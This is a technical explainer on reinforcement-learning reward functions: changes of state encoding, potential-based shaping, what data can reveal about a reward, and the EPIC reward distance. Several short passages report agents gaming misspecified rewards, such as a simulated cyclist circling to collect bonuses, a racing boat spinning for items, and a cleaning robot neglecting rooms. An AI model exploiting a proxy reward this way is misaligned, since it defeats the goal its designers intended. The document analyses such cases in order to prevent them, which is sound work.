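# Reward functions and state representation: when two specifications express the same goal

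## Rewards, states and the ways a state can be encoded

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that produce a high total reward. After every action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number determined by a reward function. Engineers often write this function by hand, but they can also train a second program to infer it from human demonstrations or judgements. In both cases, the reward function fully specifies the task, because the agent has no other information about what it should achieve.

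A reward function takes data as input, such as a thermometer reading in some unit for a heating controller, pixels or coordinates for a game-playing agent, or text for a language model. The state encoding is the rule that turns a situation in the world into this data. The same task often appears under two encodings, for example when someone replaces a sensor, moves a controller from a simulator into a building, or rewrites a specification from code into prose. This raises the question of whether the reward over the new data still expresses the old goal. Comparing the two formulas is a poor way to find out, because identical formulas can express different goals and different formulas can express the same goal.

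### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the dynamics (the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action), a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount γ between 0 and 1. The reward function gives a number for moving from state s to state s' by action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The environment is everything in the model except the reward function.

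A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return of a sequence of events is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t so that later rewards count for less. Because events can depend on chance, policies are usually judged by their expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and several policies can be optimal. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return.

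A room can be at 18, 20 or 22 °C, and it starts at 18 °C. Once an hour a controller picks a setting: "full" warms the room by one step, "low" holds its temperature, and "off" lets it cool by one step. At 22 °C "full" changes nothing, and neither does "off" at 18 °C. The reward is −|C − 20|, where C is the Celsius temperature at the end of the hour, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A thermostat policy (full at 18, low at 20, off at 22) reaches 20 °C in the first hour and stays there, for a return of 0, which is optimal because no reward is above zero. Running the heater at full brings 0 in the first hour and −2 in each hour after that, for a return of −18. Leaving it off brings −2 every hour, for a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The thermostat therefore ranks first, constant full heat second and no heat last.

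### The same room in Fahrenheit and in three labels

Suppose the supplier replaces the thermometer with one that reads Fahrenheit, and an engineer copies the formula as −|F − 20|. The highest reward is now at 20 °F, about −6.7 °C. The correct translation also changes the target to 68 °F. Since F = 1.8C + 32, the new reward −|F − 68| equals −|1.8C − 36|, which is 1.8 times −|C − 20|. The returns of the three policies are then as follows.

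| Reward | Thermostat | Always full | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance from 20 °C | 0 | −18 | −20 |
| Minus the distance from 68 °F | 0 | −32.4 | −36 |
| Minus the distance from 20 °F | −480 | −512.4 | −444 |

The translated reward multiplies every return by 1.8, so the ranking of policies does not change. Under the copied formula, the best policy is to leave the heater off permanently.

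The factor of 1.8 is harmless when this is the only reward, but it can change the optimal policy when another reward is added. Suppose each hour of heating also loses 3 points for energy use. In Celsius, keeping the room at 20 °C then loses 3 points an hour and leaving it at 18 °C loses 2, so the optimal policy is to switch the heating off. In Fahrenheit, the energy penalty is still 3 points but the cold room loses 3.6 an hour, so the optimal policy is to keep heating. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contains the general result that two rewards stay interchangeable, whatever other reward is added to both, only if they differ by a constant.

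Published controllers combine comfort with energy use in their rewards. The reward for the data-centre controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) has one term for electricity and another, with a coefficient of 0.005, for degrees outside the band from 20 to 26 °C. Anyone who rewrote that reward in Fahrenheit would have to divide the temperature term by 1.8, by adjusting either its coefficient or its normalising constant, to keep the same trade-off.

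A third encoding replaces the thermometer with three labels: "cold" below 19 °C, "comfortable" from 19 to 21 °C, and "hot" above that. In the toy room each label matches exactly one temperature, so no information is lost. In a real room, one label covers many temperatures. Both 5 °C and 15 °C are "cold", so a reward defined over the labels must give them the same value, while the original reward gives them −15 and −5. The loss also affects behaviour. If the main boiler fails and a small heater can hold the room at 15 °C instead of 5 °C, running it gains 10 points an hour under the original reward and nothing under any reward defined over the labels.

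How much this matters depends on the reward the designer started with. The comfort term in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) is 0 when the occupant's equivalent temperature is within one degree of 24 °C and −1 otherwise, so three labels with suitable boundaries are enough to compute it exactly. They are not enough for the comfort penalty in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), which is zero between 20 and 26 °C and grows by one for each degree outside that range, because the labels don't record how far outside the temperature is. The paper describes this linear form as a standard choice in building control and justifies it on the grounds that a penalty proportional to the deviation gives the learning algorithm a continuous signal.

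### Renaming, merging and duplicating

Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a renaming, because the codes change but every state still has its own. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) illustrates this with a grid of five cells. One can number the cells from 1 to 5, number them in the opposite direction, or give each a pair of coordinates, and each encoding identifies the cells equally well. The coordinates also allow a pair, (2, 1), that belongs to no cell the agent can occupy. A reward formula over coordinates will still produce a number for that pair, but the number has no effect. To carry a reward across a renaming, one translates each new code back into the old one and looks up the old reward.

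The three labels merge states so that several share one code, which is usually called state abstraction. Since the merged state needs a single reward, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a weighted sum of the rewards of its members. For example, "cold" combines 5 °C and 15 °C, whose rewards are −15 and −5. Its reward is −10 with equal weights, but −6 with nine tenths of the weight on 15 °C. The original reward does not determine which value is right, and the two original rewards cannot be recovered from either value.

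Merging states can also remove information needed to predict rewards and transitions. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, two actions lead from one state to two different successors. The same next action then leads to different places, with a reward of 0 from one successor and 1 from the other. If the two successors are merged, the expected reward of that next action depends on the agent's previous action, so no function of the merged state and the current action can give it correctly. The heating labels have the same problem. An hour at full heat may turn "cold" into "comfortable" if the room was at 18 °C, but will leave it "cold" if the room was at 5 °C.

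Duplicating is the opposite case, in which one state has many codes. If the controller gets its temperature from a camera pointed at a dial, thousands of different images, taken in different light, can all show 20 °C. Theorists study this as the block Markov decision process. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a process in which a small number of hidden states generate a large number of observations, and the agent can learn a decoder from observations back to states. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes the decoder as a function f that assigns one hidden state to each observed context; the agent does not know f in advance. A reward defined on images can be inconsistent across images of the same state. For example, it can give a bright image of 20 °C a higher value than a dim one, which gives an agent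 that controls the lamp an incentive to switch it on.

Real changes of encoding often mix these kinds. An exact conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius only renames each temperature, but if both thermometers show whole degrees, the conversion merges 69 °F and 70 °F into 21 °C.

### Four meanings of "the same goal"

In the strictest sense, two rewards are the same if they give equal values on every transition. The vehicle-cabin comfort term meets this standard after conversion to Fahrenheit, because the band becomes 75.2 ± 1.8 °F and the values remain 0 and −1. The heating reward does not, although nobody would say that the goal had changed. Equal values are therefore sufficient for sameness, but this standard is much stricter than most purposes require.

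A much weaker requirement is that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in one given environment. If the heating reward still gives 0 at 20 °C and −2 at 18 °C, but now gives −5 at 22 °C, the thermostat remains optimal. However, constant full heat drops from −18 to −45 and now ranks below leaving the heater off, so the order of the other policies has changed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows why that can matter. A user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and the mistake has no visible effect. Once A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

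Requiring the same policy ordering in one environment is a condition between these two. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards with the same ordering have the same optimal policies, but the reverse is not always true. Requiring the whole ordering is useful in practice because agreement about the best policy is little help if the agent ends up with a worse one. This is a common situation, since learning algorithms often stop short of an optimal policy, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023).

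Two rewards that rank all policies alike in one environment can rank them differently in another. Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so a move to the right ends directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other moves slip in the same way. In one choice of numbers that produces the effect, the first reward gives 1 for each of the three landing squares on the right, while the second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Under each reward, the squares on the left have the same values with opposite signs. Both rewards then average 1 for a move to the right, −1 for a move to the left and 0 for a move up or down, so they rank all policies alike. If the floor is dry and every move goes straight, the first reward favours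 going right and the second favours going left.

This is the reason for a fourth meaning, that two rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards "behaviorally equivalent" if they share their optimal policies in every environment with the same states, for any actions, dynamics and discount. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that multiplying by a positive number or adding the same constant everywhere gives a behaviorally equivalent reward. They compare the scaling to a choice between dollars and cents. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise multiplies the reward by 1.8, so −|C − 20| and −|F − 68| are the same under every meaning except equal numbers.

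Gleave and colleagues fix the states, actions and discount γ, and let the dynamics and starting states vary. They define two rewards as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping, a term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) where Φ is a function of the state. Such rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. From here on, "equivalent" has this narrow sense. Other papers use the word differently. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies it to rewards that order a given set of policies the same way.

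Two rewards that are equivalent in the narrow sense order policies the same way under all dynamics, but the converse does not hold. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays put and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps these values. Under any dynamics, both rewards favour taking that action as often and as early as possible, so they order all policies alike, yet no rescaling or shaping turns one into the other. A test for equivalence in the narrow sense can therefore report a difference between two rewards even though it would never affect an agent's behaviour.

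All four meanings compare one written reward with another, so none of them covers whether a reward matches what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues recall a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In their own example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but its reward counts only the attic. The reward therefore gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values cleaning those two rooms at 2. A translation of this faulty reward into another floor plan, language or numbering of the rooms can pass all four tests while the robot still leaves the bedroom and kitchen dirty.

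Sometimes a reward misses part of the goal because the state encoding leaves it out. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* mentions comfort measures that include humidity and air speed, but does not use them because its test building model has no sensor inputs for either. Even a perfect translation of its temperature penalty would ignore damp and draughts in a room at 21 °C.

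## Proofs for one encoding: changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm had meant the extra reward to guide the agent, but it changed the goal itself. The state encoding was the same with and without the extra reward, so the case raises the simplest version of the problem: which changes to a reward are harmless when the encoding stays fixed?

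### Paying for progress

Suppose a cyclist starts three steps from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the ride, every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Riding straight to the goal has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, since the reward comes on the third step, and riding in circles without reaching the goal has a return of 0.

Adding a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away from it makes it better for the cyclist never to arrive. The direct ride returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. A lap of two steps towards the goal and two steps back collects 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is worth 1.9 after discounting. Each lap counts for about 0.656 times the one before, so endless laps return 1.9/(1 − 0.656), or about 5.52.

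A larger reward for reaching the goal does not always stop an agent from going back and forth to collect bonuses. In Klassen's example, there is no discounting, each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step towards it earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat them forever, so its total eventually exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting an extra 3 points for each step away from the goal removes this gain. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus or penalty.

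### The shaping theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this repair as potential shaping. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s' leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential Φ(s) the designer gives each state.

The proof follows the added terms along a path of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the first n steps add

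[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same power of γ, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. These pairs cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows and only −Φ(s₀) remains.

The policy and chance determine which path the agent takes, but the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) on every path. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ordering of policies does not change. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics.

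Klassen gives a different proof that works one state at a time. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original reward into the equation for the shaped one. Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, so the best action remains the best. The same identity holds for the values under any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

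For the cyclist, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The three steps of the direct ride then give shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 3 after discounting and bring the return to 3.81. The four steps of a lap give 1.2, 1.1, −0.8 and −0.7, and the discounted total over endless laps is also exactly 3. The direct ride is ahead by 0.81, the same margin as without shaping.

Two steps of this lap earn positive shaping, and so does the whole lap (about 1.03). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that single steps round a loop may earn positive shaping, but looping cannot raise a policy's return, because the discounted total of the shaping is the same for every policy. This corrects a common summary of the theorem, that an agent can earn no shaping by going round a loop. Positive shaping on a circular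 route is therefore not enough to show that the reward is faulty.

### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. For example, suppose a task has three states, A, B and E, and ends at E. A bonus gives 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for moving from A to E or from B to E. No potential produces these numbers, because with a potential of zero at E, shaping adds −Φ(A) to every route from A to E, while this bonus adds 1 to the route through B and 0 to the direct one.

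Because of that mismatch, we can construct an environment in which the bonus changes which route is best. Suppose the agent can choose either route, and the original reward is 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better under the original reward, but with the bonus the detour earns 1 and the direct route still earns 0.5. A similar construction works for every bonus that is not a difference of potentials, as long as the original gap between the routes is smaller than the mismatch.

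Bahrpeyma notes that the converse only denies other forms of shaping a guarantee across all dynamics, though people sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must come from a potential. The same bonus is harmless, for example, if the only road from A to E runs through B, because the agent has no choice of route for it to distort. With more structure, other guarantees are possible. In a method by Forbes and colleagues that Bahrpeyma describes, the designer may add any bonus to a task that ends, provided that corrections cancel the whole bonus before the end and that no correction depends on later actions. At a discount factor of 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 one step later takes a penalty of about 1.11.

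### Conditions that later work added

The telescoping sum leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only if the path goes on for ever, so it remains when a task ends. Suppose the designer of the cyclist's reward measures distance to a landmark two steps beyond the goal, making the potential −5 at the start and −2 at the goal. Endless laps now earn shaping of 5. The direct ride earns only 3.54, because the shaping stops on arrival, and the prize brings its return to 4.35. Riding in circles therefore has the higher return again, even though every bonus was a correct difference of potentials.

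The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, where the task ends. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to Grześ (2017) and adds that a designer who lets a program learn the potential has to impose the condition explicitly, because learning does not ensure it. The condition also explains why adding the same constant to every reward can change behaviour in a task that ends. In a task that never ends, adding c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so behaviour stays the same. In a task that ends, this potential breaks the condition because it is not zero in the terminal states. For example, with 0.2 added at each step, the cyclist earns 2 for endless laps and about 1.35 for riding straight to the goal.

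Designers may also want to change the potential while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this is safe if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Each departure from a state then uses the same number as the arrival before it, so the sum still telescopes. If instead a state's potential is counted as 4 on arrival and 6 on the following departure, a discounted penalty of 2 points remains for passing through that state.

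Such mismatches can arise because many learning programs store past steps and reuse them. If the program keeps a stored step's old departure term but recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential, the guarantee no longer applies. Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives a valid shaped reward at each moment, but the reward then changes as the potential changes. If the potential depends on the learner's value estimates or memory, the proof applies to a larger process that includes those quantities, and it does not guarantee that policies optimal in the original environment remain optimal.

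Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping can be replaced by a change to the learner's initial Q-values. A Q-value is the learner's current estimate of the return from taking an action in a state. After each step, a Q-learning program moves this estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose one learner receives shaping, and a second receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). The second learner's target is higher by γΦ(s') and its old estimate by Φ(s), so its correction differs by γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Shaping adds the same amount to the first learner's reward, so both learners make the same updates throughout.

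The two agents also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions is unaffected by adding a constant to all the estimates in a state, as when they always choose the action with the highest estimate. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Where the equivalence holds, it supports treating a potential as advice about where to begin, which can affect how fast an agent learns but not which policies are best.

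### Moving reward between possible outcomes

Shaping and positive scaling leave behaviour the same under any dynamics. If the dynamics are fixed, a designer can also change the rewards for particular next states, as long as the average reward for each action in each state stays the same, because expected return depends only on that average. Skalse and colleagues call any such change successor redistribution.

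A room is at 18 °C, and there is a single decision to make for the next hour. The boiler brings the room to 20 °C with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, leaving it at 18 °C. A small electric heater always brings it to 19 °C. As in the earlier heating example, the reward is the negative of the distance from 20 °C. The boiler's reward is 0 if it works and −2 if it fails, which averages −0.4. The heater's reward is −1, so the boiler is the better choice.

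If the boiler's rewards are instead −1 when it works and +2 when it fails, the average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, the same as before. In this building the two rewards give every policy the same expected return, even though the new one is positive when the room is cold.

Suppose the boiler ages and works only four times in ten. Under the original reward, the boiler's average reward falls to −1.2, and the heater becomes the better choice. Under the altered reward, the boiler's average rises to 0.8, so the controller should keep using it, and the boiler's advantage grows as it becomes less reliable. The two averages are equal only when the boiler works with probability 0.8.

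Transitions that never happen have no weight in the average, so the designer can assign them any reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward may depend only on the state and the action, redistribution cannot change it. A designer who can state the goal in that form removes this source of ambiguity, but a heating reward based on the temperature at the end of the hour does not have this form.

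### When two rewards order all policies alike

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards produce the same policy ordering exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and successor redistribution. These changes preserve the ordering because shaping shifts all expected returns equally, scaling multiplies them by the same positive constant and redistribution leaves them unchanged.

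It is harder to prove that no other changes preserve the ordering of policies. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the average reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Policies' returns differ only because these visit counts differ. One balance equation per state constrains the counts, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it has started there or arrived. Shaping terms are exactly the reward changes that these equations cancel out, so they have no effect on the ordering. Any other change to the average rewards alters the ordering of some policies, unless it amounts to a positive rescaling.

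For the heating room with three temperatures and three settings, a reward consists of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers. Redistribution reduces them to nine averages, one for each temperature and setting. Shaping removes another three degrees of freedom, one for each state's potential, which leaves six. Multiplying all six by the same positive number doesn't change the ordering either. Methods for measuring the distance between rewards therefore first compute a canonical form, one standard representative for all rewards that differ only by these changes.

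Skalse and Abate also characterise exactly when two rewards have the same optimal policies, even if they rank other policies differently. All the rewards that keep the original optimal policies, and no others, can be built in the following way. Each state is given any value. The actions that were optimal get average rewards that achieve exactly those values, and every other action gets any average reward below what it would need to achieve them. Because the values and shortfalls can be chosen freely, two such rewards may rank nearly all suboptimal policies differently.

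### What data can settle about a reward

The same results show how much can be learned about a reward from evidence. Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function that turns the true reward into observations, such as an expert's behaviour or a person's choices between two courses of events. At best, a learning program can find a reward that would have produced the same observations. The true reward is partially identifiable, meaning the data determine it only up to a certain set of changes.

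This matters only if those changes affect what someone wants to do with the reward. A use, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, and some changes to the reward leave its result the same. The data source is sufficient for the use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result. If it isn't sufficient, more data from the same source won't help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data.

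Expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories (records of states and actions) are two common sources of data for learning a reward. Researchers often model an imperfect expert as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the expert takes every action with some probability, which falls exponentially with the return the action gives up. They can use the same kind of model for a person comparing trajectories, who then makes more mistakes when the two returns are close and few when they are far apart. The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for these sources and what they imply for the policy ordering.

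| Unlimited data from | Changes the data leave open | Enough for the policy ordering in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal expert who uses all optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No, except in trivial cases |
| A Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping and successor redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
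| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, more | Not always |

An expert who makes mistakes is more informative about the reward than a perfect one. A perfect expert never takes an inferior action, so the demonstrations don't show how much worse that action is. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones, so we can infer how much worse each action is from how often the expert takes it.

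The same holds for comparisons. Suppose a task ends after one choice between a safe action with a reward of 2 and a risky action with a reward of 3 or 0, each equally likely. The safe action is better because the risky one has an expected reward of 1.5. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks them 3, 2, 0. If the best outcome were worth 9 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same, but the risky action would be better, with an expected reward of 4.5. Error-free comparisons of outcomes cannot distinguish these two cases, so they may not be enough to find even an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. The cases could be distinguished if the person also compared gambles, or if the comparisons had Boltzmann noise.

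Comparisons of fragments leave so little ambiguity about the reward because a fragment can be as short as a single transition, or even empty. Under the standard noise model, a person prefers a transition with reward 1 to an empty fragment about 73% of the time, and the size of the reward can be calculated from this percentage. Even shaping can be detected, because it changes the value of single steps. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair often enough to measure its percentage. Few people's errors will follow the formula, and data sets are finite, so the table shows the most that each source could reveal about the reward.

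Combining two sources of data can help a learner rule out more rewards than either source alone if each source reveals changes to the reward that the other does not. For example, certain kinds of shaping change the Q-values but not the returns of whole trajectories, while redistribution changes the returns but not the Q-values.

### When the dynamics or the discount change

Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine the policy ordering in the environment where the expert acted. People often want to use the learned reward elsewhere, for example after training in a simulator, and changes to the reward that the demonstrations could not rule out may affect behaviour there. In the heating example, a learner who watched an expert with the reliable boiler could not distinguish the original reward from the one that rewards failure. Once the boiler ages, the two rewards lead to different actions.

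Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any choice of average rewards in the states and actions where the new dynamics differ from the old ones, some redistribution of the true reward has those averages in the new environment and still fits the old data perfectly. Skalse and Abate add that no guarantee is possible if the dynamics differ for even a single state and action. Whatever the true reward is, two rewards can then both fit the data and come arbitrarily close to ordering the new environment's policies in opposite ways. This affects every data source that stays the same when the reward is redistributed, including demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts.

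Rewards learned from noisy comparisons of fragments transfer better, because the comparisons determine the reward of each possible transition, not only the average. The learned reward remains correct if the new environment only changes the probabilities of transitions that were already possible. If the new environment allows new transitions, the comparisons contain no information about their rewards.

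A change of discount causes a similar problem through shaping, because the γ in the shaping term has to be the one the agent uses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with a choice between going directly to a final state and stopping once on the way. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8. Giving the stop a potential of −10 changes the detour's rewards to −9 and 12, but at 0.9 it is still worth 1.8. An agent with a discount of 0.8 values the original detour at 1.6 and the shaped one at 0.6, so it takes the detour under the original reward and the direct route under the shaped one.

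The same paper examines what happens when a learning program assumes the wrong discount or the wrong dynamics while inferring a reward from demonstrations. Its error scale runs from 0, for a learned reward with the right policy ordering, to 1, for one with the opposite ordering. For the standard models of expert behaviour, no program can guarantee an error below 0.5 if either assumption is even slightly wrong. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. A wrong assumption about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational expert is only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which leaves the policy ordering unchanged.

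These are worst-case results, and the worst cases become more extreme as the error shrinks. To move the value of the detour by 1 point, the stop needs a potential of size 10 if the discounts are 0.9 and 0.8, but 100 if they are 0.90 and 0.89. Likewise, with redistribution, the closer the two sets of probabilities are, the further apart the outcomes' rewards must be to shift the average by a given amount. A learner that considers only rewards of moderate size, or only rewards that depend on the state and action, would exclude many of these rivals. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions to get around their theorems, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which the learner cannot confirm from the demonstrations alone.

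## Proofs about distance: EPIC, DARD and STARC

The theorems about shaping, scaling and redistribution establish only whether two rewards order all policies alike. A reward learned from data will almost never match the true reward exactly, so a developer choosing between two learned rewards needs a way to measure each one's distance from the true reward, ideally with a proof that a small distance means a small loss of return.

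### Why subtraction fails

The simplest way to measure the distance between two rewards is to subtract one from the other on every transition, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This is the L2 distance, and a reward's L2 distance from zero is its L2 norm, a measure of its size. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be misleadingly large or small. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it very far from the original but leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close together but order all policies in opposite ways. In the heating room, the positive multiple gives −0.002 at 18 and 22 °C and the negative one gives +0.002. The two never differ by more than 0.004, yet a controller using the negative one would keep the room away from 20 °C.

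Another approach is to train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one. This is slow, a poor score may be due to the training algorithm, and a good score applies only to the test environment. One could also record many trajectories and check whether their returns under the two rewards correlate. Shaping makes this check unreliable when the trajectories begin in different states. It subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, so a large enough difference in potential between two starting states outweighs all other differences in the returns. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can then change the resulting distance to any value.

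Another candidate is the shortest L2 distance between any reward equivalent to A and any reward equivalent to B. That distance is always zero, because equivalence permits rescaling, so both rewards can be shrunk towards zero. Holding B fixed and dividing by B's distance from the nearest pure shaping reward fixes this, but the distance from A to B may then differ from the distance from B to A.

A pseudometric rules out that asymmetry. The distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance between two rewards is the same in both directions, and it is never more than the sum of their distances to a third reward (the triangle inequality). Unlike an ordinary distance, it can also be zero between two different rewards, as it should be for −|C − 20| and −|F − 68|. The triangle inequality helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a developer builds a stand-in that is easier to query and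 within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

### EPIC's canonical form

Gleave and colleagues call their pseudometric EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping, then scale.

To remove shaping, choose one distribution over states and another over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from the state distribution and an action A from the action distribution. The canonical form of a reward R is

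C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is the average over the random draws. The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let h(s) be the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state, and let H be the average of h over all states. The canonical form is then

R(s, a, s') + γh(s') − h(s) − γH.

This is the original reward R plus shaping with potential h, minus a constant. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant is a kind of shaping, so the canonical form is equivalent to R.

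Shaping R with any potential Φ whose average over states is m changes the reward by γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s, h(s), changes by γm − Φ(s), because the landing state contributes γm on average and the departure subtracts Φ(s). So γh(s') − h(s) changes by γ²m − γΦ(s') − γm + Φ(s). H changes by γm − m, so −γH changes by −γ²m + γm. The three changes sum to zero, so R and its shaped version have the same canonical form. The cancellation requires S and S' to have the same distribution, since otherwise m would stand for two different averages.

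In the canonical form, the average reward for moving from any state to a random one is 0. Only one shaped version of a reward has that property, so two rewards share a canonical form only if they differ by shaping.

A world with two states, 0 and 1, and a single action is small enough to check by hand. Let γ be 0.5, weight both states equally, and let the reward be 1 for entering state 1 and 0 for entering state 0. Then shape this reward with the potential Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2.

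| Transition | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the original reward, h is 0.5 in both states and H is 0.5, so the reward for moving from 0 to 1 becomes 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the shaped reward, h(0) is 1, h(1) is −1 and H is 0, so the reward for the same move becomes 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The two rewards also match in the other three rows.

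### EPIC's second step: correlation

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms across transitions, weighted by a coverage distribution. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so the Celsius and Fahrenheit rewards are at distance 0. The formula obeys the rule about detours because it equals half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical forms after each is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

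In the two-state world, the shaped and unshaped rewards are at distance 0. Correlating the raw rewards without the canonical form would give a ρ of about 0.71 and a distance of 0.38. A reward for entering state 0 is at distance 1 from a reward for entering state 1. A reward that gives 1 only for the move from 0 to 1, and nothing for staying in state 1, is at distance 0.53 from the reward for entering state 1.

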